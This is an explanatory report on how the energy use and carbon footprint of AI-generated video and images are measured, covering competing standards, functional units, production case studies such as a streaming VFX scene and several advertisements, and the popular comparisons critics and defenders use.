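Standards bodies have not agreed on one method. AFNOR, the French national standards body, published a framework for "frugal" AI, AFNOR Spec 2314, in June 2024, according to the *Engagement Kit for Frugal Artificial Intelligence within your organisation* (2025) from Ecolab, part of the French government. The framework's figures cover a year of operation. The figure for an AI system includes training, retraining and inference for a stated number of queries, and the figure for an AI service adds the web servers and users' devices needed to reach everyone who uses it.

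The Green Software Foundation's Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) for AI specification produces a rate, such as emissions per token or per image, instead of a yearly total. The foundation's *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose* describes it as an extension of ISO/IEC 21031:2024, an international standard for software emissions. The specification has one score for the provider, covering development, training and deployment, and another for the consumer, covering inference and monitoring. The foundation divided these stages according to who can reduce the emissions.

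The newest of the three is ITU-T L.1801, which the UN's telecommunications agency wrote jointly with ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI's *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026) contains the same rules. Both documents treat initial training as part of producing the system, and inference and later retraining as part of using it. All of these count towards the total, but training must also be reported separately.

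| | AFNOR Spec 2314 | SCI for AI | ITU-T L.1801 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a unit | one year of service for all users | one image or token | "X bytes of video" |
| Training | in the system's total | in the provider's score | in the total, and shown separately |
| Inference | in the system's total | in the consumer's score | in the total, and shown separately |
| Idle capacity | not specified | included | users share the whole infrastructure according to usage |
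| Making the hardware | included | included | included |

All three count most of the same equipment. The main difference for someone making a clip is training, which SCI for AI leaves out of the consumer's score. Adding the provider's score to the consumer's would give a figure closer to the L.1801 total, but the provider would first have to express both per clip, which again requires forecasting.

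L.1801 has the most extensive rule for models built from other models. It divides the energy used to train a foundation model (a general model that developers adapt for many uses) by the estimated volume of inference and, where known, the number of models derived from it. Under this rule, Open-Sora 2.0's share would include part of the energy used to train Flux, the image model it started from. ETSI warns that such estimates should be used with caution because the number of users keeps changing.

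The methods also differ on how to count emissions from electricity. L.1801 gives preference to market-based emissions, which reflect the power a company has chosen to buy, while the Carbon Trust asks companies to report location-based emissions, with market-based figures optional. Using the two carbon intensities that Google reports, the short clip's 102 Wh would correspond to 35 g of location-based emissions or 10 g of market-based emissions. Two companies could therefore use the same electricity, each follow a recognised method, and report emissions that differ by more than a factor of three.

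### Describing the clip

A footprint also needs a functional unit, a precise description of the output it refers to. For video, the Carbon Trust proposes a 5-second clip at 720p and 30 frames per second, generated with 50 denoising steps. It would like providers to publish the same figure for 1080p and 2160p (4K), so that users can see how much a higher resolution adds to the footprint.

The Carbon Trust considered two measures that could have covered clips of any size. Tokens already serve this purpose for text. A megapixel-frame is one million pixels in one frame, so a clip's total is its resolution in megapixels multiplied by its number of frames. Applying both to three Wan2.1 clips shows why neither works:

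| Clip | Tokens | Megapixel-frames | GPU energy | Energy per megapixel-frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 720p, 81 frames | 76,500 | 75 | 79 Wh | 1.1 Wh |
| 720p, 192 frames | 176,400 | 177 | 381 Wh | 2.2 Wh |
| 1080p, 192 frames | 396,900 | 398 | 1,847 Wh | 4.6 Wh |

The energy per megapixel-frame more than quadruples across the rows, whereas a good unit would have the same energy in each. Energy per token varies in almost exactly the same way, because each token stands for a block of 1,024 pixels and a thousand tokens are therefore roughly one megapixel-frame. The energy needed to compare tokens with one another grows with the square of their number, which neither measure reflects. Neither measure accounts for the number of denoising steps either. Making the same clip in 25 steps would take half the energy, but the number of tokens would be the same.

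The example in L.1801, bytes of video, seems even weaker. The size of a video file depends on how heavily it is compressed after generation. A crowded scene makes a larger file than an empty one, although the model uses the same energy for both. However, ETSI tells analysts to add a description of quality and to choose a unit that suits their comparison.

The last term in the Carbon Trust's unit, the number of steps, is a weakness because it describes how a clip is made rather than anything a viewer can see. A distilled model that needs only four steps can't meet the description, though such models used about 98% less energy in tests. It would make more sense to fix the length, size and frame rate, require a minimum quality, and have the provider state how many steps it used. The Carbon Trust includes steps because they strongly affect energy use, and acknowledges that users often can't find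 out the number.

The proposed unit also has more frames than the clip behind the Carbon Trust's best-known result. Five seconds at 30 frames per second is 150 frames, while the Wan2.1 clip has 81. By the formula, 150 frames would take about 240 Wh on the GPU, three times as much as the 81-frame clip. The Carbon Trust's range of 49 to 88 g for that clip would rise to roughly 150 to 270 g.

### From direct measurement to proxies

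The Carbon Trust ranks four ways to find the electricity that computing equipment uses for one clip:

1. Measure each clip directly. This suits data-centre operators, who have access to the machines.
2. Predict the energy from the settings, with a formula like the one for Wan2.1. This suits companies that offer a model but don't run the data centre.
3. Measure all the electricity used for inference over a period, such as a year, and divide it by a suitable quantity, such as megapixel-frames.
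4. Use a published proxy, such as an average per second of video. Most users have no other option.

Megapixel-frames are an odd entry on this list, since the Carbon Trust rejected them as a functional unit. Suppose the service used a metered 700 kWh to make 1,000 short and 1,000 long clips. Dividing that energy in proportion to megapixel-frames gives 208 Wh for each short clip and 492 Wh for each long one. Dividing it in proportion to the energy the formula predicts gives 120 Wh and 580 Wh. Megapixel-frames therefore make a short clip's energy use appear over 70% higher than the formula does.

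This also suggests that the second and third methods would work better together than separately. A formula is useful for comparing clips, but it can leave out idle machines and other loads, so its results may not add up to the total electricity used. A provider could measure that total with a meter, which doesn't show how much each clip used, and then use the formula only to divide the total among the clips.

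A Carbon Trust estimate of the energy used to enlarge video with AI shows why proxies are last on the list. The Carbon Trust started from a price of 10 cents per second of one-megapixel video, converted it to an equivalent number of text tokens, and applied an estimate of the energy per token. The result was between 3.7 and 22 Wh, a sixfold range. The method also assumes that an enlargement service and a chatbot use the same amount of energy for each dollar they charge.

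### One clip from the GPU to the life cycle

The default Wan2.1 clip shows how these choices add up. The Carbon Trust estimates that its life-cycle emissions are 49 to 88 g on the US grid. The factors in the Carbon Trust's appendix reproduce that range, with 93 Wh for the machine instead of the 90 Wh that Delavande and colleagues recorded:

| Step | Adds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | | 79 Wh |
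| Rest of the machine | 14 Wh | 93 Wh |
| Cooling and power losses (PUE of 1.1) | 9 Wh | 102 Wh |
| Emissions from that electricity | | 42 g |
| Training, at 0.1 to 1.0 times inference | 4 to 42 g | 46 to 84 g |
| Manufacturing, at 5% of the final total | 2 to 4 g | 49 to 88 g |

The training assumption accounts for 38 g of the 40 g range. The range doesn't reflect any uncertainty in the clip's electricity use, which Delavande and colleagues measured closely. The consumer score under SCI for AI excludes training, so it would be near the bottom of the range.

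The width of the range also depends on which inputs the Carbon Trust varied. It fixed manufacturing's share of emissions at 5%, although the share was 11% to 34% for the four language models it reviewed. Using those shares would widen the clip's range to between 52 and 127 g. They may be too high for a clip made on the US grid, because manufacturing accounts for a larger share when electricity is clean, and at least one of the four models was trained on a low-carbon grid.

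The settings matter more than any of these assumptions. With the same factors, an 81-frame clip at 1080p would cause about 220 to 410 g of emissions, and even the low end of that range is more than twice the highest value at 720p.

Moving the work to a cleaner grid lowers the result too, but by how much depends on where the training took place. The Carbon Trust's factors set training as a multiple of inference emissions on the same grid. This makes training look cleaner when a user generates the clip in France, even if the developer trained the model in the United States. Keeping training on the US grid gives a different answer:

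| Where the clip is generated | Electricity only | With training on the same grid | With training in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42 g | 49–88 g | 49–88 g |
| United Kingdom | 23 g | 27–50 g | 29–69 g |
| France | 7 g | 10–18 g | 13–53 g |

Generating the clip in France cuts its emissions from electricity by 84%. If the clip is also assigned a large share of the emissions from training the model in the US, its total falls by only 40%. Choosing a French data centre doesn't reduce the training emissions, so a studio needs to know where the model was trained before it reports a total.

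### What one more clip adds

All the figures so far are averages, which divide a total among the outputs that share it. Marginal energy is the extra energy that one more request causes. A company needs averages for its annual footprint because they add up to the total. The relevant figure for someone deciding whether to make another clip is marginal energy, which can be higher or lower than the average.

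In the tests by Chung and colleagues, the chatbot model Qwen 3 32B used 0.209 joules per token with 128 requests in a batch and 0.151 joules with 512. Producing one token for every request therefore took 26.8 joules in the small batch and 77.3 joules in the large one. The 384 extra requests added 50.5 joules, or about 0.13 joules each. That is 37% less than the average in the small batch, because the GPU was already drawing power and had room for more work.

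One 720p video clip nearly fills an H100, so its marginal energy depends mostly on whether a GPU is free. The sensor would record 79 Wh during the 410 seconds it takes to generate the default clip, whether the GPU was already on or was turned on for the clip. Suppose an idle H100 draws 100 watts. If the GPU would otherwise have sat idle, the clip adds only about 67 Wh, because the GPU would have used 11 Wh anyway. If the operator instead turns on another GPU for an hour to generate the clip, and no other request uses it, the clip adds 167 Wh.

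The marginal training energy of one clip is zero because the model already exists. The marginal manufacturing energy is also zero, unless making the clip wears out the hardware sooner. But demand from many users affects how many GPUs a company buys and whether it trains a successor model. Counting this energy as zero is therefore sensible for one person making one clip but misleading for a broadcaster planning to make a million.

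Electricity grids have marginal emissions as well. When demand rises, the extra power comes from whichever plants can increase their output, and these may be much dirtier than the grid average. The parent standard of SCI for AI (ISO, 2024) has a clause on marginal carbon intensity at a given location. At France's average carbon intensity, the default clip causes about 7 g of emissions. If a gas plant emitting 400 g per kWh supplied the extra electricity, the clip would add about 41 g, almost the same as at the US average intensity.

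## Whole productions: advertisements and visual effects

A studio making an advertisement or a film scene may generate hundreds or thousands of clips and use only a few. It rejects clips that have the wrong movement or lighting, or that don't match the shots around them. Clients also ask for changes, and the Carbon Trust notes that some contracts require a minimum number of revisions. The energy used for a finished work therefore depends more on the number of attempts than on its running time.

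Few productions have published data on any of this. When the Carbon Trust released its study in June 2026, it knew of no earlier life-cycle study of generated video of high enough quality to use in a finished work.

### A 53-second scene with a new background

The Carbon Trust studied a fast-moving scene from a streaming series. The crew filmed it against a plain background, and a visual-effects studio used generative AI to replace that background with a more complex setting that would have been hard to film. The finished scene is 53 seconds long and runs at 24 frames per second in 2160p (4K).

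Artists used a cloud image generator to restyle key frames and a cloud video service to make "clean plates", which are versions of a shot with unwanted elements removed. They restyled the footage itself with open video models on the studio's own workstations. All the clips were 720p, so the studio used another cloud service to enlarge the chosen ones.

The studio made 687 clips in the cloud and 1,450 on its workstations, and enlarged 87 of them. At about three enlarged clips per shot, the scene has roughly 29 shots, each of which took about 74 clips. If the cloud clips lasted eight seconds each, as the Carbon Trust assumes, they alone add up to 92 minutes of video. The clips the studio didn't enlarge were not all wasted, because a clean plate can be the starting point for a later stage.

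The studio's back-up plan was conventional rendering, in which artists build a 3D model of the setting and computers calculate how each frame should look. The Carbon Trust compared the two methods on the average US grid:

| | AI, actual project | AI, three times the clips | Rendering, low | Rendering, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips generated | 2,137 | 6,411 | none | none |
| Workstation time | 2,935 hours | 8,805 hours | 66,145 hours | 201,248 hours |
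| Workstation electricity | 794 kWh | 2,381 kWh | 16,791 kWh | 51,087 kWh |
| Emissions (CO2e) | 900–2,100 kg | 2,000–5,500 kg | 8,500 kg | 25,000 kg |

The electricity row excludes cloud services. Based on the Carbon Trust's factors, generating and enlarging clips in the cloud would add roughly 360 to 470 kWh. That would bring the AI total to about 1,200 kWh, a fourteenth of the low estimate for rendering.

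### Which inputs the studio measured

The studio measured its workstations' electricity use and running time, and counted the images it generated. Most of the other inputs are estimates. The cloud video service charged in credits, so the Carbon Trust converted the credits to seconds of video at 15 credits per second, based on prices from Runway, a video-generation company. It then estimated the energy use with the formula for the smaller Wan2.1 model, although the service may have run a very different model.

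Nobody rendered the scene conventionally, so the studio estimated all the figures for that method from its records of comparable projects. The range is wide because producers ask for different numbers of changes, and each change can mean rendering a shot again.

The published factors also give a rough breakdown of the AI total:

| Part of the AI total | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation electricity | 326 kg | 326 kg |
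| Making the workstations | 59 kg | 59 kg |
| Training the models run on workstations | 1 kg | 1,016 kg |
| Cloud clips | 110 kg | 198 kg |
| Enlargement | 12 kg | 110 kg |
| Remainder, probably mostly artists' computers | about 390 kg | about 390 kg |
| Total | 900 kg | 2,100 kg |

The assumption about training the open models accounts for about 85% of the difference between the low and high totals. The Carbon Trust's middle assumptions for training and enlargement give a total of about 1,000 kg, so the project's actual total was probably nearer the bottom of the range.

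The high training value also depends on the assumption that clips from these models use an average of 93 Wh each, about a sixth of what the studio's clips used. If other users' clips used as much energy as the studio's, the same training emissions would be spread over more electricity, so the studio's share would fall from 1,016 kg to about 170 kg, and the top of the range would fall to about 1,260 kg.

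### About 550 Wh per workstation clip

Dividing 794 kWh by 1,450 clips gives 548 Wh per clip. Each clip took about two hours of workstation time at an average of 271 watts.

This is a rare measurement from a real production, and it is higher than most results from test machines. Generating a 5.4-second 720p clip on an H100 used 90.5 Wh with the smaller Wan2.1 model and 415 Wh with the larger one, counting the GPU, processor and memory.

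Clip length could explain the difference. The Wan2.1 formula gives about 450 Wh for an eight-second clip from the smaller model on the same equipment. If the studio generated clips of that length, its figure would be only about 20% higher than the formula's. But the average shot in the finished scene lasts 1.8 seconds. For a clip that short, the formula gives about 28 Wh of GPU energy, which would make the studio's figure surprisingly high.

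The studio's workstations were probably also less efficient than an H100. The electricity measured covers the whole machine, and may include failed jobs and time spent waiting between clips. Restyling footage also takes more work than generating video from a text prompt, because the model has to process the original video.

### Three times as many attempts

The Carbon Trust considered the team relatively efficient, so it also calculated emissions for a case in which the team made three times as many clips. Emissions would be only 2.2 to 2.6 times as high, because the calculation keeps the number of enlarged clips at 87 and apparently keeps the artists' computer time about the same.

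More attempts would probably take artists more time. Tripling the remainder in the breakdown as well would raise the highest AI estimate by about 780 kg, to roughly 6,300 kg, which is still below the lowest estimate for rendering.

Enlarging only the chosen clips saved a lot of energy. According to the Carbon Trust's factors, enlarging one eight-second clip to 2160p uses between 0.24 and 1.5 kWh, possibly more than generating the clip. At the higher value, enlarging all 2,137 clips would have used about 3,100 kWh, nearly four times the electricity the workstations used.

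### When the advantage disappears

The Carbon Trust also considered a British production choosing between cloud generation at 1080p in US data centres and rendering on its own workstations in the UK. It concluded that the emissions would not differ significantly, given the uncertainty. The higher resolution and the UK workstations both favour rendering, because generating an eight-second clip at 1080p takes nearly five times as much energy as at 720p, and electricity in the UK causes about half the emissions it does in the US.

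The same factors show how much the result depends on the number of attempts and the choice of model. These totals exclude images, enlargement and artists' computers:

| Method | Emissions |
|---|---|
| Rendering on UK workstations | 5,100–15,400 kg |
| 2,137 cloud clips at 1080p, smaller Wan2.1 model | 1,600–2,900 kg |
| 6,411 cloud clips at 1080p, smaller Wan2.1 model | 4,800–8,700 kg |
| 2,137 cloud clips at 1080p, if the model used 4.6 times the energy | 7,300–13,300 kg |

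AI keeps its advantage if the team makes 2,137 clips with a small model, but not if it makes three times as many or uses a model as demanding as the larger Wan2.1. In France, rendering would cause emissions of about 2,400 to 7,300 kg, which overlaps even the lowest of the three cloud ranges.

The main comparison also favours AI by assuming that the studio would generate AI video at 720p and enlarge it, but render every conventional frame at the full 2160p. The low estimate of 66,145 hours is 52 workstation-hours for each of the scene's 1,272 frames, including repeated renders. A studio could render at 1080p, with a quarter of the pixels, and enlarge the result. If rendering time fell in proportion, emissions would be about 2,100 to 6,200 kg, excluding enlargement and artists' computers. The low end of that range is close to the highest estimate for the actual AI project.

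Enlargement might not work equally well for every rendered shot, and the studio's workflow may have needed full-resolution frames. Even so, the 8,500 kg estimate is for one way of rendering the scene, and a conventional method that used less energy might have been available.

### A 30-second advertisement

The other detailed case comes from fifty-five, a French data agency owned by The Brandtech Group. According to Le Fil IA's *Comment réduire l’empreinte carbone des vidéos générées par IA* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French trade article, the agency analysed a 30-second advertisement that a team had made for a client in 2025.

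The team generated about 500 texts to prepare prompts, 4,000 images to choose the starting pictures, and 926 video clips. This caused about 120 kg of CO2e emissions. The clips were 17% of the outputs but caused 93% of the emissions.

That is about 120 g per clip and 2 g per image or text. At the Carbon Trust's figure of 49 to 88 g for the smaller Wan2.1 model's default clip, 926 clips would come to 45 to 81 kg. The two results are reasonably close, given that the advertisement's clips may have been longer or made with a larger model.

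The 120 kg is a modelled figure. The agency measured two open models, Stable Video Diffusion and CogVideo, and added data from two earlier studies. Its calculator extrapolates to other settings, and for an untested model it uses data from models with the same architecture. As Le Fil IA points out, this method gives an order of magnitude but not an exact figure for each tool.

The study also estimates that more efficient working practices could have cut the total to 40 kg. If the images and texts had stayed the same and the whole saving had come from making fewer clips, the team could have made only about 260 clips instead of 926. Using short, low-resolution drafts could provide part of the saving, so the number of clips would not have to fall as far. The team had no training in these practices when it made the advertisement, and the 40 kg estimate has not been tested on a second production.

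The agency estimates that an amateur who makes fewer than 50 clips and no storyboard might cause a thirtieth of the emissions. That is about 4 kg, or roughly 33 clips at 120 g each.

Location makes a larger difference in the agency's figures than in the Carbon Trust's. The agency estimates emissions for a two-second clip at nearly 12 g on US servers and about 1 g in France, a factor of about 12. The grid averages used by the Carbon Trust differ by a factor of only 6.4, so the two studies must use different emissions data or count different things.

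The full report is available through a form on The Brandtech Group's *A deep dive into the environmental cost of Gen AI* (2025). That page dates the video chapter May 2025, but the chapter must be later if it uses a study from July 2025. The page also lists Fruggr, the company that reviewed the study, among its contributors, so the review was not fully independent. The parent company, The Brandtech Group, also has a commercial interest, since it describes itself as a leader in generative AI marketing (2025).

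### Coca-Cola's 70,000 clips

Coca-Cola's one-minute holiday advertisement for 2025 took 70,000 AI-generated clips, according to its creators. The Carbon Trust cites the climate writer Ketan Joshi's estimate of 27 tonnes of emissions, from 70 MWh of electricity, but its own alternative assumptions give 2.6 tonnes.

Both estimates use the same number of clips and similar carbon intensities:

Joshi: 70,000 × 1,000 Wh = 70 MWh; × 0.386 kg per kWh = 27 tonnes

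Carbon Trust: 70,000 × 90 Wh = 6.3 MWh; × 0.410 kg per kWh = 2.6 tonnes

The whole gap therefore comes from the difference in energy per clip. Joshi's figure implies 1 kWh per clip. This is close to the doubtful 944 Wh for a CogVideoX clip and to the 936 Wh for a Sora clip, a figure near the top of the plausible range.

The lower estimate is also questionable, because the 90 Wh covers only the machine running the smaller Wan2.1 model. Using the Carbon Trust's own life-cycle range for the same clip would give 3.4 to 6.2 tonnes.

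Other evidence gives results between and below the two published estimates:

| Assumption | Electricity per clip | Emissions for 70,000 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi's estimate | 1,000 Wh | 27 tonnes |
| Workstation clips from the streaming series | 548 Wh | 15.7 tonnes |
| Larger Wan2.1 model at 720p, with a PUE of 1.1 | 457 Wh | 13.1 tonnes |
| Average clip in fifty-five's study | not published | 8.4 tonnes |
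| Smaller Wan2.1 model at 720p | 90 Wh | 2.6 tonnes |
| Distilled Wan2.1 model at 480p, GPU only | 2.3 Wh | 0.07 tonnes |

The last row would apply only if the advertisers had made every clip with a very fast model at low resolution, which is unlikely for a major campaign. They could have used such a model for early drafts, though, and a more demanding one for the clips they kept.

The number of clips is unusual as well:

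| Production | Clips | Clips per finished second | Emissions per finished second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming scene | 2,137 | 40 | 17–40 kg |
| fifty-five's advertisement | 926 | 31 | 4 kg |
| Coca-Cola's advertisement | 70,000 | 1,167 | 43–450 kg |

Coca-Cola's creators made about 30 times as many clips per finished second as the other two teams. Their count might include very short tests or clips for several versions of the advertisement. If so, dividing it by one minute overstates the effort behind each second. The figures in the emissions column can't be compared directly, because the streaming scene's figure includes artists' computers, manufacturing and training, while fifty-five's covers only generation.

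### Production carbon calculators

Producers use online calculators to estimate emissions from travel, power, catering and sets. Many in Britain and Ireland use the one run by Bafta albert, the screen industry's sustainability organisation. According to *AI's carbon question* (2026), published on 1 December by the broadcasting trade outlet IBC, this calculator captures emissions from conventional production fairly well but doesn't compare them with those from AI. The article suggests that new research-based benchmarks could soon make that comparison possible.

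Bafta albert launched a new version of its toolkit on 16 September, according to Screen Ireland's *Current BAFTA Albert toolkit to close on 16th December 2026*. *Surviving the Switch* (2026), a guide for producers by the consultancy Picture Zero, lists the calculator's 13 top-level categories. They include cloud computing, post-production services and energy, but none is named for AI.

The AI emissions of a production like the streaming scene could therefore be recorded in several places. The cloud clips might be counted under cloud computing and the workstation clips under energy, or all of them under post-production if an outside studio did the work. The total could still be correct, but nobody could work out the AI share from it.

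Producers using the new toolkit are also expected to check their footprints against their spending. This works for fuel or flights, where an invoice usually shows what the production bought, but less well for an AI subscription, because the same number of credits can buy clips that take very different amounts of energy. Picture Zero warns that the toolkit's data-entry spreadsheet has no field for the source of a figure, so a metered 794 kWh would look the same as a guess.

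Advertising has moved faster to measure AI's footprint. AdGreen worked with the carbon data company Hiili to add AI use to its carbon calculator for advertising productions. In France, Publicis, AXA, Engie and La Poste have formed an alliance to build an open-source tool for estimating the footprint of AI-made advertising, and five other companies, including L'Oréal and Renault, have joined them (Clubic's *Les géants français s'unissent contre la face cachée de l'IA générative* (2026)).

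These tools still need a figure for the energy used per clip, but producers can record their own usage. The Carbon Trust advises them to record the number of clips by model and resolution, the attempts per shot, and the electricity and hours used by local workstations. It also suggests running AI work as a separate project in a cloud account, so that the provider's carbon reports show it separately from other computing. With those records, a studio could recalculate an old production's footprint if a provider later published its energy use per clip.

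## The comparisons critics and developers use

Most people see the energy used to generate a picture or clip only as a comparison, such as a phone charge or an hour of microwave cooking, and never as a figure in watt-hours. Critics tend to choose comparisons that make generated media look wasteful, while defenders tend to choose ones that make its energy use look small. Readers can check either kind by tracing the sources of the two energy figures being compared.

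### One image and one phone charge

The best-known comparison equates one AI image with one phone charge. It comes from *Power Hungry Processing*, a 2023 survey in which the least efficient image model used 11.49 Wh per image. An early version of the paper compared this with 12 Wh, the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure for charging a smartphone. According to Green Building Law Update (2023), that figure is rounded up from 11.6 Wh, which is the 14.46 Wh used over 24 hours of charging minus the 2.86 Wh that only kept a full battery topped up.

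The agency then raised its figure to 22 Wh in January 2024, so the published version of the paper gives the image's energy use, which had not changed, as about half a charge.

Neither version describes a typical image:

| Image | Energy | Images per 12 Wh charge | Images per 22 Wh charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least efficient model in the 2023 survey | 11.49 Wh | 1 | 2 |
| Average in that survey | 2.9 Wh | 4 | 8 |
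| Median in that survey | 1.35 Wh | 9 | 16 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, doubled for the rest of the server | 0.63 Wh | 19 | 35 |
| Most efficient of 17 models in 2025 | 0.086 Wh | 140 | 260 |

Gizmodo's *Generating AI Images Uses as Much Energy as Charging Your Phone* applied the comparison to Midjourney and DALL-E, although the survey included neither. It also said such models may produce more carbon than driving four miles. That comparison fits 1,000 images, not one, since the most carbon-intensive model emitted 1,594 g per 1,000 images and a typical American car emits about 400 g per mile.

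TechRadar's *5 power-hungry appliances that use less energy than generating an image* makes a different comparison, equating an 8.4 Wh phone charge with about seven ChatGPT images. That implies 1.2 Wh per image, the same as MIT Technology Review's estimate for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with 50 steps. OpenAI has not published an energy figure for its images, so the "ChatGPT" figure is probably the one for Stable Diffusion.

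Copying can introduce much larger errors. *Modest, artistic, and radical solutions to the environmental impact* (2026) cites the same survey for a figure of 300 g of CO2 per image. At the survey's carbon intensity of 297.6 g per kWh, each image would need about 1 kWh, nearly 90 times what the least efficient model used. The survey reports emissions per 1,000 queries, so the figure probably comes from misreading these as emissions per image.

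Raicu, in *The Environmental Impact of Generating Images with AI*, repeats the headline comparison between generating an image and charging a phone, but rightly adds that users keep refining their prompts until they get an image they like. At 0.63 Wh each, 19 attempts would use about as much energy as a 12 Wh phone charge.

### Ten phone charges for a clip

Wang Hongzhi, the head of China's National Energy Administration, told a press conference on 26 June 2026 that generating a five-second high-definition video clip takes as much electricity as charging ten phones, according to TMTPost's *国家能源局：AI生成5秒钟高清视频用电量相当于给10部手机充电，将强化算电协同部署*. Wang used the comparison to explain why China plans its computing centres and power supply together. iFeng's *AI到底有多饥渴* (2026) quotes Wang as saying the phones would be fully charged. Neither report names a model or a source for the figure.

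Ten charges would be 120 Wh with the older American figure and 220 Wh with the newer one. Published results for clips of about five seconds fall on both sides:

| Clip | Energy | 12 Wh charges | 22 Wh charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video, 704 × 512, machine only | 3.7 Wh | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Smaller Wan2.1 model, 720p, with data centre | 100 Wh | 8 | 5 |
| Larger Wan2.1 model, 720p, with data centre | 457 Wh | 38 | 21 |
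| Newer CogVideoX, MIT Technology Review | 944 Wh | 79 | 43 |

Ten charges is therefore a reasonable round number for a high-definition clip made with standard open software, but it is too low for a large model and far too high for a small or distilled one.

### Microwaves, e-bikes and steaks

The microwave comparison comes from *We Did the Math on AI's Energy Footprint* (O'Donnell and Crownhart, 2025), the MIT Technology Review article that gave 3.4 million joules (944 Wh) for a CogVideoX clip. TechRadar's *You'll be as annoyed as me when you learn how much energy* equates this with running a microwave for over an hour. Energy Central's *We did the math on AI's energy footprint* also compares it to riding 38 miles on an e-bike.

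The conversion is roughly right. The article equates 6,706 joules with eight seconds of microwave use, which implies about 840 watts. At that power, 3.4 million joules would last 68 minutes. A microwave sold as 800 watts may draw about 1,200 watts from the socket, because the label gives its heating power. At 1,200 watts, the same energy would last 47 minutes.

The comparison uses a weak figure for the energy per clip. Running times for this model suggest about 120 to 210 Wh per clip on an H100, enough to run a microwave for 9 to 15 minutes or ride the e-bike 5 to 8 miles.

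Some attempts to correct the figure also contain mistakes. One reader of Masley's blog treated a clip as 80 separate images at 6,706 joules each and got 149 Wh. But 6,706 joules is the article's figure for a text answer from a large language model. The article's figure for an image, 2,282 joules, would give 51 Wh. Neither estimate is sound, because a video model processes the frames together in compressed form.

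Another version compares generating video with grilling a steak. A reporter cooked one on an electric grill connected to a power meter, and it was barely done after 110 Wh and looked good after 220 Wh. In a set of tests on six-second clips at 480p, 110 Wh was also the most energy used to generate a clip. The reporter used that figure to estimate 110 kWh for a short film made from 1,000 clips, but these were eight seconds long and at 720p, which has more than twice as many pixels. The larger Wan2.1 model used 415 Wh for only 5.4 seconds at 720p, so the film could have taken well over four times the estimate. It could also have taken much less, because the reporter used commercial services that may run faster models.

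### One person's yearly electricity

Defenders of AI often compare the energy used by one request with that used by other everyday activities. The University of Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) assumes that a ChatGPT query uses 2.9 Wh and an electric oven uses 4 kWh in an hour, and concludes that roasting one tray of potatoes uses as much energy as 1,379 queries.

The comparison between text queries and an hour of oven use probably overstates the energy used by both. At OpenAI's later figure of 0.34 Wh for an average query, 4 kWh would cover nearly 12,000 queries, more than the comparison claims. Many ovens use less than 4 kWh in an hour because the thermostat switches the heating off for part of that time. The same 4 kWh would generate about 6,300 images at 0.63 Wh each, but only 40 video clips at 100 Wh each.

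A year of regular use is a better test than a single output. Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*, put residential electricity use at 4,437 kWh per person in the United States and 349 kWh in India. The table compares several invented habits with those totals, using energy figures from open models:

| Daily habit | Energy per year | Share of a US resident's home electricity | Share of an Indian resident's |
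|---|---|---|---|
| 10 images at 0.63 Wh | 2.3 kWh | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| 10 songs at 3.3 Wh | 12 kWh | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| 1 clip at 100 Wh | 37 kWh | 0.8% | 10% |
| 1 hour of a generated game, at most 725 Wh | 265 kWh | 6% | 76% |
| 20 clips at 100 Wh | 730 kWh | 16% | 209% |

The defence works well for images and songs. It also works for an American who makes an occasional clip, but not for someone who makes dozens a day. The Indian column shows how much the result depends on whose electricity use is the baseline.

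Defenders can also get the arithmetic wrong. The accountancy magazine AB gives 0.03 to 0.4 g of CO2e for a text query and says that even tens of thousands of prompts a month may add up to only a few kilograms a year. At 10,000 prompts a month, those figures give 3.6 to 48 kg a year. Generating the same number of 720p video clips, at 42 g each for electricity on the US grid, would emit about 5 tonnes a year.

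### Adding up the totals

Critics reply that small amounts add up. O'Donnell and Crownhart make this argument about text, images and video. Futurism says that a few seconds of microwave use isn't much, but that the impact would be huge if everyone did it hundreds of times a day.

Counting more people does not by itself rebut the defence, because their other electricity use adds up too. If all 340 million Americans made one 100 Wh clip a day, the total would be about 12 TWh a year. That is about 17 times the estimate by Coignion and colleagues for the world's AI video sector in 2026, but only 0.8% of the electricity Americans use at home.

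The reply is stronger when it concerns growth or location. A person who goes from one clip a day to twenty uses twenty times as much energy on clips, and a local grid may struggle to supply a new data centre even if the share of national electricity use is small.

Critics also tend to quote totals for all AI. Energy Central reports that US data centres used 200 TWh in 2024 and that AI alone could use up to 326 TWh a year by 2028. That projection is 450 times the estimate for AI video in 2026.

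The same problem affects *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), which adds AI to DICE, a well-known model of the economy and the climate. It finds that AI causes a net increase in emissions unless climate policies become stricter. The result depends partly on the assumed policy, a carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year. The study is relevant to AI's overall effect on the climate, but it can't show how much of the increase comes from pictures or songs.

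### AI compared with a human illustrator

Other defenders compare AI with the person who would otherwise have done the work. Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, conclude that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less carbon than a human writer per page of text, and 310 to 2,900 times less than a human illustrator per image.

The estimate for the illustrator starts with an average project price of $200 and an hourly rate of $62.50, which imply 3.2 hours per illustration. The average American's yearly footprint of 15 tonnes, divided by all the hours in a year, is 1.7 kg an hour. At that rate, an illustration causes about 5,500 g of emissions. For an illustrator in India, the figure is 690 g.

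The AI figures are much rougher. For DALL-E 2, the team reused its estimate for a ChatGPT query, 2.2 g including training. For Midjourney, it started from a remark by the company's chief executive that an image might take 5, 10 or 50 quadrillion operations. It then assumed the highest value and an A100 running at peak speed, which gave 40 seconds, 4.5 Wh and 1.9 g per image, excluding training. Assuming peak speed lowers the estimate, but using the highest operation count raises it.

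Newer measurements suggest that about 2 g per image is, if anything, high. The dispute is about the 5,500 g.

### Objections to the human footprint

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the result on social media and said that AI emits three to four orders of magnitude less than people working by hand or with a computer. Sasha Luccioni, who co-wrote the 2023 survey of AI energy use, objected in VentureBeat that a person's whole footprint can't be attributed to their profession, and that comparing humans with objects makes no sense.

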